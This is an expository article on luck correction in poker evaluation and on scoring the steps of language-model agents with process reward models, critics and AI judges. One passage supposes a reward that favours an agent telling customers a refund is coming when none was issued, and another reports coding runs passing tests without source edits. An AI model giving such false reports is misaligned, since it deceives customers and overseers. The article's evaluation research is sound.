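Burch and colleagues compared the methods on a million simulated hands of two-player no-limit poker, with a program playing against itself. The last column is based on the square of the standard deviation.

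| Method | Standard deviation (chips per hand) | Hands needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| Raw winnings | 26.0 | 100 |
| MIVAT | 21.3 | 67 |
| MIVAT, averaged over possible private cards | 16.1 | 38 |
| AIVAT | 8.1 | 10 |

AIVAT achieved this tenfold reduction with a rough value model that couldn't distinguish most card situations. In a toy version of poker small enough to solve almost exactly, AIVAT removed 99.8% of the standard deviation when the program played itself. When the opponent called or raised at random, the value model no longer matched the play, and AIVAT removed only 75%. The estimated win rate was still accurate, at 0.691 chips per hand compared with a true value of 0.694.

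### DeepStack and Pluribus

In late 2016, 33 professionals from 17 countries played 44,852 hands of two-player no-limit poker against the program DeepStack. DeepStack won by 492 mbb/h, with a margin of error of 220. With AIVAT, the estimate was 486 and the margin of error was 40. DeepStack recalculated its strategy at every turn, and these calculations gave AIVAT an unusually good value model. Schmid reports that eleven players finished all 3,000 hands asked of them, and that DeepStack was ahead of all eleven, ten of them by a statistically significant amount. Without the correction, 3,000 hands would usually be far too few to tell whether DeepStack was better than a single opponent.

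Correcting for luck changed who seemed to have won when Pluribus, a program for six-player no-limit poker, played professionals. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) describes a match of 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, from a pool of 13. Pluribus's raw result was −70 mbb/h, with a standard error of 88, according to *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026). At a dollar a chip, that is a loss of about $7 per hand, or some $70,000 over the match. After correction with AIVAT, its estimated win rate was 48 mbb/h, with a standard error of 25. Facebook AI, which announced the result, wrote that at a dollar a chip Pluribus "would have won an average of about $5 per hand".

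The two figures are compatible. With this much luck in the results, a player with a true win rate of 48 mbb/h would be behind after 10,000 hands about 29% of the time, and at −70 mbb/h or worse about 9% of the time. The corrected estimate is better because it has the same long-run average and less than a third of the standard error. It is still not very precise. The one-sided p-value for Pluribus winning at all was 0.028, and a 95% interval around 48 just includes zero. A second experiment also suggests that Pluribus was winning. Two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, and the program won by 33 mbb/h with a standard error of 15.

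Brown and Sandholm couldn't apply AIVAT fully to the professionals, because nobody knows how likely a person is to bluff or fold. They used a simpler correction for the private cards. They also left out 13 extra hands played after the planned 10,000, although including them would have raised Pluribus's win rate from 47.7 to 50.9.

### Fitting the value model to the hands it judges

The published proofs allow any value model, but Kim and Sandholm used the Pluribus hands to show that choosing the model after seeing the hands can go badly wrong. They gave a separate adjustable value to every situation that arose in the 10,000 hands or could have arisen from a different card. A computer then tuned these values on the same hands they would be used to evaluate.

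In the first experiment, the correction was tuned only to minimize the spread of the corrected results. All 14 players, including Pluribus, appeared to win by more than 2,000 mbb/h, about 20 times what would already be an immense win rate. The standard errors were between 25 and 113, so each result looked precise, but they can't all be true because one player's winnings are another's losses. The tuning rewarded corrected results for being close to each other, regardless of whether they were close to the right number.

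The second experiment tuned the values to make a chosen player look as much like a winner as possible, and then as much like a loser. Each of the 14 players came out as both a significant winner and a significant loser on the same hands, with p-values below 10⁻⁶⁰ in both directions.

This doesn't contradict the proof, which assumes that the average in step 2 is independent of the card. The tuned values depend on which cards came, so the average does too. Tuning them is the same as seeing the card and then picking whichever of three models gives the most flattering result, except with far more models to pick from.

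Kim and Sandholm's rule is to fix the value model before seeing the data. White and Bowling followed it in their test by keeping the 50,000 test hands out of the fitting. Kim and Sandholm know of no published evaluation that broke the rule, and they stress that the original Pluribus result was correct. I think the rule should also cover milder choices, such as trying five reasonable value models and reporting the one with the best result. An analyst who does this is using the data to choose the model, even without tuning anything.

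### Giving uncertain hands less weight

Value models are more reliable in some situations than in others, so Kim and Sandholm also propose calculating how uncertain each hand's corrected result is and giving the more uncertain hands less weight.

The hand with two $50 stakes shows how the uncertainty carries over. Write W for the model's value after a winning card and L for its value after a losing one. The corrected result is

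- 50 − W + (0.25W + 0.75L) = 50 − 0.75W + 0.75L if the player wins,
- −50 − L + (0.25W + 0.75L) = −50 + 0.25W − 0.25L if the player loses.

Suppose W and L each have an error variance of 16, and their errors are unrelated. The variance of the corrected result is the sum of each error variance times the square of its coefficient, which is 0.75² × 16 × 2 = 18 for a win and 0.25² × 16 × 2 = 2 for a loss. Kim and Sandholm weight each hand by one divided by its variance, so a losing hand here counts nine times as much as a winning one. If the estimates are independent and the variances are right, this weighting gives the smallest possible variance.

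The new weights can also bias the average, as this example shows. With the vague model, the corrected results are +35 and −45, and their ordinary average is the correct −25. The new weights lower the average to about −42 because they count the losing hands more. In general, the weighted average is biased whenever the weights are correlated with the results.

Kim and Sandholm tested the method on the Pluribus hands. Pluribus's action probabilities are not public, so they could correct only for luck in the cards, as MIVAT does. They divided the hands into ten parts and evaluated each part with a value model fitted to the other nine.

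| Method | Win rate of Pluribus (mbb/h) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Raw winnings | −70 | 88 |
| White and Bowling's value model | −98 | 85 |
| New value model, equal weights | −25 | 99 |
| New value model, weighted by uncertainty | −22 | 75 |
| AIVAT, with Pluribus's probabilities | 48 | 25 |

The weighting reduced the new value model's standard error from 99 with equal weights to 75, which cut the number of hands needed by 43.0%. With equal weights, the model did worse than no correction, probably because each fit used only 1,000 hands. The weighted model needs about 27% fewer hands than raw winnings, but its result is still three times as uncertain as AIVAT's.

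Kim and Sandholm estimate the bias in the weighted result at only 3 mbb/h, but at 80 for two other value models. With those models, weighting moved Pluribus's win rate from −80 to about zero while reducing the standard error only from 83 to 74. Kim and Sandholm argue that all three models should be free of bias in theory, since each model's uncertainty estimate doesn't depend on the values it predicts. That doesn't seem to be enough, because a hand's weight and its result both depend on which card came, as the $50 example shows. An evaluator who uses this method should also report the equally weighted average, and distrust the weighted one if the two are far apart.

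### Which conditions fail for AI agents

Evaluators of AI agents on real tasks would like the same guarantee, but they can rarely meet the conditions of the proof. The first condition is knowing the probability of everything that could have happened. Those probabilities can be calculated for a 52-card deck. But when an agent books a trip, a website may be down or a hotel may have just filled up, and nobody knows how likely either was or could list all the alternatives. The condition is easier to meet in simulated tasks. White and Bowling suggest treating each call to a simulator's random number generator like a card, and comparing the value of the state before and after it.

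Correcting for the agent's own choices is also more promising, because a language model calculates a probability for each piece of text it could write next. An evaluator with access to these probabilities could correct for random choices, as AIVAT does for bluffs. The full correction would need values for far too many possible messages. The evaluator could instead draw a few alternatives at random from the same model and average their values. This would keep the long-run average correct but add some noise.

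The other condition is that the value model must be fixed in advance. Evaluators control this, but it is easy to get wrong. Anyone who adjusts the model on the runs being judged, or gives it a run's outcome before it scores the earlier steps, makes the mistake that Kim and Sandholm demonstrated.

Poker also has an exact final result, because anyone can count the chips. On many real tasks, a person or another AI model has to judge whether the agent succeeded. Luck correction preserves the average of the scores it starts from, so if the judge is too generous, the corrected average will be too high by the same amount.

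## Scoring the steps of a language-model agent by its chance of success

A language-model agent might search a website, read the results, run a program and write to a customer before it either completes its task or fails. A *process reward model* scores each of these steps. If each score estimates the chance that the agent will complete the task from that point, it works like a win probability model in football. The state is everything the agent has done and seen so far, and the baseline policy is whichever agent takes the remaining steps.

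Suppose a language-model agent for an airline is moving a customer to another flight, and after reading the fare rules it has a 70% chance of success. It searches for flights by date, which on average raises the chance to 75%. But this search finds only one seat, on a late flight, and the chance falls to 50%. As in sport, the realised value added of −0.20 is the sum of +0.05 for the decision and −0.25 for luck. The chances are harder to estimate than in sport, because there are no records of thousands of earlier attempts at the same request.

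### Correct steps and promising steps

The first process reward models scored solutions to mathematics problems, either by whether the steps were correct or by their chance of leading to a right answer. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained one model of each kind. The first learned from human labels that showed whether the steps so far were correct, and the second learned from whether the final answer was right. Lightman and colleagues (2023) also used human experts to label each step, which gives good labels but is slow and expensive, as *MM-PRM* (2025) points out. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, avoided the need for experts by defining a step's quality as its potential to lead to the correct answer, which a computer can estimate.

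On short arithmetic problems, the two kinds of score are similar. Uesato and colleagues found that the scores from the model trained on final answers matched the human step labels better than the labels it was trained on, perhaps because a wrong step usually spoils the answer. But a right answer can still contain a wrong step. This happened in 12.4% of the right answers from their best model trained by reinforcement learning on final answers alone, compared with 3.8% for their best method using step labels.

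Whether an agent's step is correct can be a poor guide to how it changes the chance of success. An agent that clicks the wrong button can often press "back" and lose only a step. But an agent with only six steps to buy a product lowers its chance of finishing if it uses four of them to read product pages, even if none of those steps is a mistake. Correctness still matters when people will rely on the reasoning, so *PRO-Step* (2026), which scores systems that search for documents before answering, checks both the logic of each step and whether the retrieved passages support it.

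### Rerunning the agent from a given point

The direct way to estimate a state's value is to let an agent continue from it many times and count the successes. Wang and colleagues had a language model finish each partial solution eight times. They considered labeling the solution's last step with the share of attempts that reached the right answer, or more simply with 1 if any attempt did and 0 otherwise. They trained a process reward model to predict the simpler label, so that it could score new solutions without repeated attempts at finishing them.

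*From Actions to Understanding* (Kaur, Padhi and colleagues, 2026) used reruns to score agents in simulated households and science experiments. In one household task, the agent had to put a roll of paper next to the toilet. It began well by moving to the toilet and searching the shelves, but then it tried to use a drawer that did not exist and failed the task. A grade for the whole run would mark the good early steps as failures. Kaur and colleagues add that a successful run can also contain bad steps from which the agent recovered by accident.

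Reruns are a noisy way to find such steps. If the true chance of success is *p*, the standard error of the estimate after *n* reruns is √(p(1 − p)/n). With *p* = 0.5 and 16 reruns, this is √(0.25/16), or 12.5 percentage points.

Scoring a step requires the difference between two such estimates, one from before the step and one from after it. When both chances are near 50%, the standard error of the difference is √(0.5/n). For a five-point difference to equal two standard errors, the standard error must be 0.025, so

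n = 0.5 / 0.025² = 800 reruns per state.

Even with 800 reruns per state, a step that truly adds five percentage points to the chance of success would pass the two-standard-error test only half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 1,600 reruns per state. With only 16, the step would appear to lower the chance of success about a third of the time. A run of 30 steps has 31 states, so scoring every step with 800 reruns per state would take 24,800 reruns.

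Training a process reward model on many noisy labels reduces this problem, because errors partly cancel across similar states, so the model can be more accurate than any single label. But the simpler label loses information that averaging does not easily restore. It shows whether success is still possible, but hardly distinguishes a poor position from a good one. With 16 reruns, a state with a 20% chance of success gets a label of 1 about 97% of the time, and a state with an 80% chance gets it practically always.

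Reruns also require the evaluator to put everything back as it was. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives sending an email and deleting a file as examples of actions that make this impossible. Once a customer has read the agent's email, the evaluator cannot undo that. If the reruns start before the email is sent, 800 of them could send the customer 800 emails. A simulator avoids both problems, but the estimate then depends on how accurately it simulates the customer.

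A step's value also depends on who finishes the task, just as a sharp chess move is good only for a player who can follow it up. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) recommends scoring each step by its advantage, the reinforcement-learning name for expected value added, under a separate agent called the *prover*. A prover that succeeds 99% of the time from every state gives every step a score near zero, and so does one that nearly always fails. A useful prover succeeds more often after good steps than after bad ones. However, its scores measure a step's value to the prover, which may differ from its value to the agent that took it.

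### AgentPRM's promise and progress

In *AgentPRM*, Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) built a process reward model for agents around two quantities. *Promise* is the chance of success after an action, which is Q(s, a) in the notation used for sport. *Progress* is Q(s, a) − V(s), the expected value added.

They explain progress with an agent that must log in before it can post a comment on a web page. Going to the log-in page takes the agent away from the target page, so a score based on distance from that page would fall, even though the task is impossible without this step.

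The example is a good argument against measuring distance, but it doesn't show why progress should be measured as well as promise. Suppose the agent often forgets to log in, so its chance of success is 40% before it opens the log-in page and 85% afterwards. An accurate estimate of promise already gives the step a high score. Promise and progress always rank the actions available in the same state identically, because progress subtracts the same V(s) from each action's promise.

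Ranking actions by the chance of success after each one can give a different order from ranking them by how much each one changed that chance, if the actions start from different states. One action might reduce the chance of success from 80% to 78%, and another might raise it from 30% to 45%. The second was the better decision relative to its starting point, even though the first leaves the agent more likely to succeed.

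AgentPRM produces only one number per action, its promise. Training accounts for progress by adding a penalty for errors in the predicted change between consecutive steps. Suppose the target values for two consecutive actions are 0.50 and 0.60. A model that predicts 0.55 and 0.65 is 0.05 too high both times but gets the change right, while a model that predicts 0.55 and 0.55 has errors of the same size and misses the change entirely. Both models incur the same penalty on promise, but only the second incurs the extra penalty.

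Xi and colleagues calculate the change by subtracting the previous action's promise from the current action's. The difference equals progress only if the environment responds predictably, as they assume. Otherwise, it also includes luck in how the environment responded to the previous action. In the airline example, the search had a promise of 75%, but its result left the agent with a 50% chance of success. An average next choice would then score −0.25 because of the missing seats.

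Xi and colleagues trained the model on complete runs instead of rerunning the agent from each step. The target for each action is a weighted average of the model's predictions from that step on and the final result. With their settings, the final result gets all the weight for the last action and about 60% for an action ten steps earlier. This method takes less computation than reruns, but errors in the predictions also enter the targets.

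They tested AgentPRM by letting it guide a search. The program kept eight partial runs at a time, considered eight next actions for each, and continued with the eight that scored highest. These are the results with the small language model Qwen2.5-3B as the agent:

| Method | WebShop (online shopping) | BabyAI (moving objects in a grid) | TextCraft (making items in a game) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned agent without search | 46.0 | 67.4 | 29.8 |
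| Search with a model of the final result | 57.0 | 83.7 | 43.3 |
| Search with promise only | 54.5 | 89.1 | 44.3 |
| Search with AgentPRM | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 |

The WebShop and TextCraft figures are success rates in per cent, and the BabyAI figures are average rewards on a scale up to 100. With about 100 tasks per benchmark, a success rate of 76% has a standard error of roughly four points, so the lead in WebShop is convincing but the lead in BabyAI is not. Removing the progress penalty made the results worse, so the gains do not come only from the different way of setting targets.

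A wider search sometimes lowered the success rate. With an even smaller agent in WebShop, the success rate under the final-result model fell from 19.5% to 8.0% when the search grew from two partial runs with two actions each to eight partial runs with eight actions each. A search that considers more candidates has more chances to find one that the scoring model overrates.

In a separate comparison, labeling each step with 16 reruns took 1.9 times as many tokens (the pieces of text a language model reads and writes) as AgentPRM's method in WebShop and 2.8 times as many in BabyAI. The rerun labels also produced worse process reward models. In WebShop, the wide search succeeded 70.5% of the time with rerun labels and 76.0% with AgentPRM's. But Xi and colleagues labeled a step 1 if any rerun succeeded, so the comparison doesn't show how well reruns would have done if the label had been the share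 of reruns that succeeded.

### The progress advantage

Oh and colleagues propose a score that needs neither reruns nor a separate process reward model. Developers commonly finish training a language model with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded actions more likely. They also limit how far the model may move from an earlier version, the *reference model*. The *progress advantage* compares the probabilities that the two models give to the same action:

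progress advantage = β × log(π\*(a) / π_ref(a)).

π\*(a) is the trained model's probability for action *a*, π_ref(a) is the reference model's, and β sets the strength of the limit. An action's score is positive if training made the action more likely. Four steps connect this score to expected value added.

1. In each state, ideal training chooses the probabilities π(a) that maximise the sum over all actions of π(a) × [Q(a) − β log(π(a)/π_ref(a))]. Q(a) is the expected reward after action *a*, minus the later penalties for moving away from the reference model.
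2. The solution is π\*(a) = π_ref(a) × exp(Q(a)/β) / Z, where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.
3. Taking logarithms and multiplying by β gives β log(π\*(a)/π_ref(a)) = Q(a) − β log Z.
4. Putting this back into the sum in step 1 shows that its maximum is β log Z. This is the state's value V under the training objective, so the progress advantage equals Q(a) − V.

Q already averages over the possible responses from a website or a customer, so the evaluator doesn't need to know how likely each one was. In theory, luck after the action therefore doesn't affect the action's score.

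For example, suppose β = 0.1 and the reference model is equally likely to choose either of two actions, worth 0.70 and 0.50. Training raises the probability of the better action to 88%. That action's progress advantage is 0.1 × log(0.88/0.50) ≈ +0.057, and the other's is 0.1 × log(0.12/0.50) ≈ −0.143.

These scores are zero for an action whose probability training left unchanged. Oh and colleagues describe them as measured from the trained model's average action, but that average is worth 0.88 × 0.70 + 0.12 × 0.50 ≈ 0.676. V is only 0.643 because it also subtracts the penalty for moving away from the reference model. A rare third action worth 0.66 would therefore get a positive score despite being worse than the trained model's average, and the trained model's own choices average +0.033 instead of zero.

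Oh and colleagues first used the score to choose the best of eight runs. The table gives the average success rate over four benchmarks, which cover function calling, online shopping, office work and airline customer service. Gemma4-4B and Qwen3.5-9B are small models with public weights.

| Run chosen | Gemma4-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| One of the eight at random | 33.1% | 54.7% |
| The best according to ThinkPRM-14B, a trained process reward model | 33.6% | 54.9% |
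| The best according to the progress advantage | 38.8% | 62.1% |
| A successful run whenever there is one | 45.4% | 67.5% |

The progress advantage achieved more than half of the possible improvement for Qwen3.5-9B and slightly less than half for Gemma4-4B. But in the office tasks, both models did better by making a single attempt with their most likely choices than with the progress advantage.

The second test was to predict which airline and retail service runs had succeeded. The measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen successful run scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one, so guessing gives 0.5. The progress advantage averaged 0.781 on airline tasks and 0.671 on retail tasks across four models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which judged the same runs after they had ended, scored 0.644 on airline tasks and 0.818 on retail tasks. There were only 50 airline tasks, and for one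 model the 95% interval ran from 0.44 to 0.96. Oh and colleagues do not claim a statistically significant improvement.

The formula scores each token, and an evaluator can combine these into scores for steps and then runs by taking the average, the minimum or several other summaries. Oh and colleagues tried 25 combinations and reported the best for each setting, so these results also depend partly on choices made after the fact. With one fixed combination per test, the progress advantage still ranked first of eight methods for choosing runs, but second to Claude Sonnet 4.6 for predicting success. They picked the fixed combinations from results on the same benchmarks, so even these rankings probably overstate its performance a little.

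On WebShop, they also compared the progress advantage with their own reproduction of AgentPRM, using the same eight runs for each task. The progress advantage chose a successful run in 35 of 100 tasks and AgentPRM in 33, a difference too small to show that either is better.

### What the progress advantage inherits from training

The derivation assumes that training reached its best possible solution and that the evaluator has the exact reference model. For most public models, only the developer can check the first assumption, and the second is often false because developers rarely release every intermediate version. To test the effect of a wrong reference, Oh and colleagues trained their own small model on two puzzle games. In Sokoban, where moves always work as intended, the true reference let them pick a successful run from 128 attempts for each of 64 starting positions. An earlier version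 of the reference model improved on random choice by only 4.1 percentage points.

In the other game, FrozenLake, the intended move works only 80% of the time. All references gave similar improvements there, and all stayed far below what a perfect chooser could achieve. A decision grade should leave part of this gap. Two runs with equally good choices get similar scores even if one slips on the ice, so choosing by score cannot reliably pick out the lucky run.

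A more serious problem is that Q means expected reward in training, which may not be the chance of completing the task. Suppose the training reward was too generous to agents that told customers a refund was on its way, whether or not they had issued it. Training would make that message more likely, and the progress advantage would give it a positive score. The trained agent and its evaluator would share the same error, because both come from the same reward. (Training against a flawed score has further effects on the agent itself.)

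β is usually unknown too, so evaluators leave it out and use the logarithm alone. The scores can then rank actions, but nobody can read them as percentage points of success.

### Learned success estimates on long tasks

Many reinforcement-learning programs already train a *critic*, a value model that predicts future reward, alongside the agent. In *From Outcomes to Steps*, Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026) tested whether an ordinary critic could tell better actions from worse ones. They stopped agents partway through household and shopping tasks, sampled several possible next actions, and ran the agent several times after each. They checked how often the critic's scores ranked two actions in the same order as the results of the reruns.

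Near the end of a task, the critic ranked actions better than chance. Far from the end, its agreement with the reruns fell close to the 50% expected from guessing. Its predictions of the total reward were also worse far from the end, but they remained somewhat informative. A critic that helps tell promising runs from hopeless ones can therefore still be nearly useless for grading an early step.

Noise in the reruns may account for part of the decline. If two actions differ by five percentage points and each gets 16 reruns, the reruns will often rank them in the wrong order, so even a perfect critic would agree with that ranking only about 63% of the time, excluding ties. Early actions may also differ less in value, because the agent has more time to recover, which would bring agreement closer to 50%.

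In SCALE, Liu and colleagues' own method, the critic also predicts the chance that the agent will complete the task. An action gets credit for the change in that prediction and, with decreasing weight, for later changes. SCALE then reduces this credit if the predictions have been unreliable.

SCALE measures the critic's reliability in two ways and multiplies the two measures to weight its success credit. The first uses the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted chance and the result, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. If half the runs succeed, always predicting 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25. A critic that scores 0.15 removes 40% of that error, so its first measure is 0.4. The second measure, *explained variance*, is the share of the variation in results that the predictions account for. If this critic's predictions are right on average, the two measures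 are equal, and its success credit gets a weight of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

Neither measure tests whether the critic can grade a step. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of success, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. A critic that predicts 90% throughout each easy task and 10% throughout each hard one has a Brier score of 0.09 and a weight of about 0.41. But its prediction never changes until the result is known, so it cannot distinguish a good step from a bad one.

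According to Liu and colleagues, if the predicted chance of success is never off by more than five percentage points, SCALE's average credit ranks two actions correctly whenever their true chances differ by more than ten points. If the difference is smaller, the ranking may be wrong, no matter how many runs the evaluator averages.

Qwen2.5-7B agents trained with SCALE completed 83.8% of WebShop tasks, compared with 68.7% for the standard method with an ordinary critic and 79.7% for the best other method. Tests with parts of SCALE removed are more informative about the step scores. These tests used Qwen3-8B on two tool-use benchmarks and measured the average success rate over four attempts.

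| Version | BFCL-v4 | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Full SCALE | 51.75% | 49.12% |
| Without the reliability weight | 48.00% | 45.83% |
| Success predicted, but not used for credit | 46.25% | 43.97% |
| Credit only for the immediate change in predicted success | 39.75% | 31.14% |
| Standard method with an ordinary critic | 36.25% | 26.68% |

Training on the immediate change, which is the realised value added of a single step, was worse than giving no success credit. This is probably because one step usually changes the true chance of success only slightly, so errors in the two predictions can be larger than the change. Counting later changes too adds evidence, including the final result, but also makes the score depend more on luck and on the agent's later choices.

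In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) compare only runs of the same task, so that differences in difficulty between tasks don't affect the comparison. Their model, Precog-RM, converts the actions and responses in a run into a list of numbers and measures whether the run is closer to known successes or to known failures. They tested it on tasks it had not seen in training, leaving out any that the agent always completed or always failed. With about 33 labelled runs per task for comparison, its AUROC was between 0.925 and 0.950 in customer service, and between 0.777 and 0.865 in medical diagnosis. It also worked on agents whose runs were not in its training data, though less well.

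Precog-RM can also score unfinished runs, and Gill and colleagues used it to stop training runs early once their outcome seemed clear. This cut computation by up to 47.3% with little effect on the agent's success rate. Stopping a run early only requires recognising that it is failing, but grading a step also requires knowing whether that step caused the failure. An agent that apologises to a customer several times may be more likely to fail, but the apologies could be a response to an earlier mistake, in which case removing them would not rescue the run.

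## Judging an agent's run after it has ended

Evaluating a run after it has ended makes it possible to use the full record of what the agent did and what each step led to. This makes mistakes easier to find, but it also creates a risk of outcome bias, because the final result can influence how earlier steps are scored. The risk exists whether the evaluator is a formula that compares the run with earlier solutions or an AI model that reads the run and scores its steps.

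### Lucky passes

Coding agents are usually graded only on whether their finished code passes the tests. In *AGENTLENS*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) examined how agents arrived at their fixes. They collected runs in which eight language models, all using the same agent program, tried to fix real bugs in public software projects. Forty-seven of the bugs had enough passing runs to make comparisons, leaving 1,136 passes and 679 failures. They rated 20.2% of the passes "ideal", 69.1% "solid" and 10.7% "lucky". They describe a lucky pass as a correct fix reached through a weak process, such as retrying blindly, undoing earlier progress or skipping the final checks.

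| Model | Runs passed | Rank by passes | Rank by process | Lucky share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.9% | 1 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.8% | 2 | 1 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 3 | 6 | 18.7% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 64.6% | 4 | 7 | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.9% | 5 | 8 | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 45.9% | 6 | 5 | 15.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.9% | 7 | 4 | 7.6% |
| GPT-4o | 34.9% | 8 | 3 | 4.1% |

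GPT-4o moved furthest, from last place to third. The process ranking covers only passing runs, so GPT-4o might have ranked higher because it passed only on easy bugs. But the ranking stayed the same when Sahoo and colleagues limited the comparison to the 22 bugs that every model had fixed at least once. Newer models have since replaced all eight, so the method matters more than the ranking.

The process score takes four steps to compute.

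1. A program labels each action as exploration (reading and searching), implementation (editing), verification (testing) or bookkeeping. Its labels agreed with the consensus of five people and two language models 93.8% of the time.
2. The program merges several passing runs on the same bug into a branching map, always leaving out the run it is about to grade. Runs share a path where they took equivalent actions, and the path splits where they differed.
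3. The program compares the graded run with the map and computes a score out of 100. Of the total weight, 43% goes to how many of the map's actions and kinds of work the run includes, and another 22% to how closely it follows their order. A quarter goes to *coherence*, which falls when the agent moves backwards or retries blindly, and a tenth to whether the run passed.
4. A passing run counts as lucky if it scores below 47 and as ideal if it scores 70 or more.

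Coherence is the share of forward moves among all forward and backward moves, with a deduction for blind retries. An agent that reads the code, edits it and runs a successful test makes two forward moves and scores 1.0. If a second agent's test fails and it reads more code, edits again and passes, it makes four forward moves and one backward move, which gives 4/5 = 0.80. A careful programmer would also go back to the code after a failed test, so if both agents' first guesses were equally good, the second agent scores lower only because its guess was unlucky.

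### How results enter the process score

Every passing run gets the same ten points for passing, so they don't change the order of the passing runs. They do affect how models rank when Sahoo and colleagues average over all of a model's attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 averages 53.5 and GPT-4o 52.8, but GPT-4o would lead 49.3 to 45.8 without the ten points.

The cutoff for a lucky pass also depends on results. It comes from a related score, whose weights Sahoo and colleagues tuned on 278 other runs to distinguish passes from failures. They took the value that best separated the two groups, 46.4, rounded it up to 47 and applied it to the process score, so a lucky pass is roughly a passing run that scores like a failed one.

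The map is built only from runs that passed, so it leaves out sensible approaches that failed through bad luck and can include poor ones that happened to work. On 30 of the 47 bugs, the runs available for building the map included at least one lucky pass. Rebuilding the maps from a different selection of runs also changed the lucky share, from 10.7% to 8.3%.

The score thus measures resemblance to solutions that worked. The method never estimates the agent's chance of success before and after each choice, as expected value added would require. In one run, GPT-5.2-Codex reproduced a bug, fixed it and tested the fix. The run scored only 37, and so counted as lucky, because it matched 11.3% of the reference solution. Sahoo and colleagues class 15 of the 122 lucky passes as valid alternatives like this one. Without them, the lucky share falls to 9.4%.

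Some of the behaviour in the definition of a lucky pass is more common in ideal runs. Blind retries occurred in 39.3% of lucky passes and 44.5% of ideal runs, and loops that undid earlier progress occurred in 18.0% and 47.6%. However, the retries in lucky passes wasted more steps, 11.4 per instance compared with 2.7 in ideal runs. The program flagged missing checks more often, in 94.3% of lucky passes, although only 57 of the 122 had no verification step at all.

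It is also doubtful that the label identifies luck. An agent that passes by luck would usually fail if it tried again, so low process scores among passing runs should be most common on bugs that agents often fail to fix. But the average score of a bug's passing runs had no correlation (0.00) with the bug's failure rate. A better test would check, for each pass labeled lucky, how often the same model fixed the same bug in its roughly four other attempts.

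Reading the whole run can still reveal problems that the tests miss. One bug accounted for 16 of the lucky passes, and in two of the passing runs on that bug, the agent never edited the source code, according to the paper's case notes. Either an edit is missing from the records or the tests passed without a fix.

### When trial and error is sound

Trial and error can be the best strategy if attempts are quick and the tests are reliable. Suppose an agent can either guess at a fix, with a 30% chance of being right each time, or first study the code for six minutes, which raises the chance to 90%. If each test takes one minute and editing takes no time, guessing takes 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3 minutes on average and studying first takes 6 + 1/0.9 ≈ 7.1 minutes. If each test takes ten minutes, guessing takes 33 minutes and studying first takes 17.

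Now suppose the tests let through 5% of wrong fixes. Each guess has a 30% chance of being right and a 0.7 × 0.05 = 3.5% chance of being wrong but passing, so about one accepted fix in ten is wrong. If the agent studies first, about one in 180 is wrong. Repeated guessing creates more chances for a wrong fix to pass a faulty test. It is also a bad strategy when a failed attempt does lasting harm, such as deleting a customer's data.

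Repeating a failed action unchanged makes sense only if it may have failed by chance, such as from a dropped connection. Other waste is harder to excuse. In one run, GPT-4.1 made a one-line fix and passed the relevant tests at step 43, then reread the same directories for another 57 steps. The run used 2.6 million tokens.

Evaluators can write the standard along with the task instead of building it from successful runs. *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems* (Gritta, Paul and colleagues, 2026) did this in a small study of 20 research questions, each with a checklist of required steps. On a question about Formula 1 racing, GPT-4.1-mini scored 97 out of 100 for following the steps but got the answer wrong, while GPT-4.1 scored 84 and got it right. GPT-4.1 lost points for adding up the drivers' scores without running a program. A checklist like this measures whether the agent followed a procedure.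 Whether skipping the program was a bad decision depends on how often the model adds incorrectly and how serious an error would be.

### Asking whether a step helped

An AI judge can score steps without a map or a checklist, but its scores depend heavily on the question it is asked. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), who are not the team behind SCALE, tested this in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* with six AI models. Three were *decision models*, which return a choice or a score instead of writing text. The judges scored single actions from ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent types commands to complete chores.

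Liu and colleagues showed the judges either the run up to the action or the whole run, after removing any labels that stated the result. They asked either how likely the agent was to complete the task after taking the action, or whether the action had made a useful contribution. The second question came with a reminder that later failure doesn't cancel earlier progress and later success doesn't justify a detour.

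These are the average scores that a decision model called JEV gave to actions in 462 runs, with the whole run visible:

| Question | Actions that achieved a subgoal | Other actions | Actions that changed nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the task succeed? | 0.632 | 0.604 | 0.577 |
| Did the action help? | 0.659 | 0.440 | 0.298 |

Within the same run, the gap between useful and useless actions was 0.05 with the first question and 0.36 with the second. The gap was larger with the second question for all six judges.

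The first question asks for the agent's chance of success at each step, which the run's ending doesn't settle. Liu and colleagues explain that a judge that can see the whole run can give the same answer at every step by reporting how the run ended, which is outcome bias.

However, the comparison is somewhat unfair to the first question, which is about the chance of success, while the second is about what the action contributed. AgentPRM makes a similar distinction between promise and progress. Even perfect estimates of the chance of success might therefore not separate useful actions from useless ones. A fairer test would compare each estimate with the previous one.

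Liu and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, by adding JEV's scores to the usual training signal, which depends only on the result. The table gives the trained agents' success rates in ALFWorld and WebShop, the online shopping test.

| Scores added in training | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| None (results only) | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| Will it succeed? Run so far visible | 79.0% | 67.7% |
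| Did it help? Run so far visible | 78.3% | 66.6% |
| Will it succeed? Whole run visible | 69.3% | 68.3% |
| Did it help? Whole run visible | 82.9% | 71.4% |

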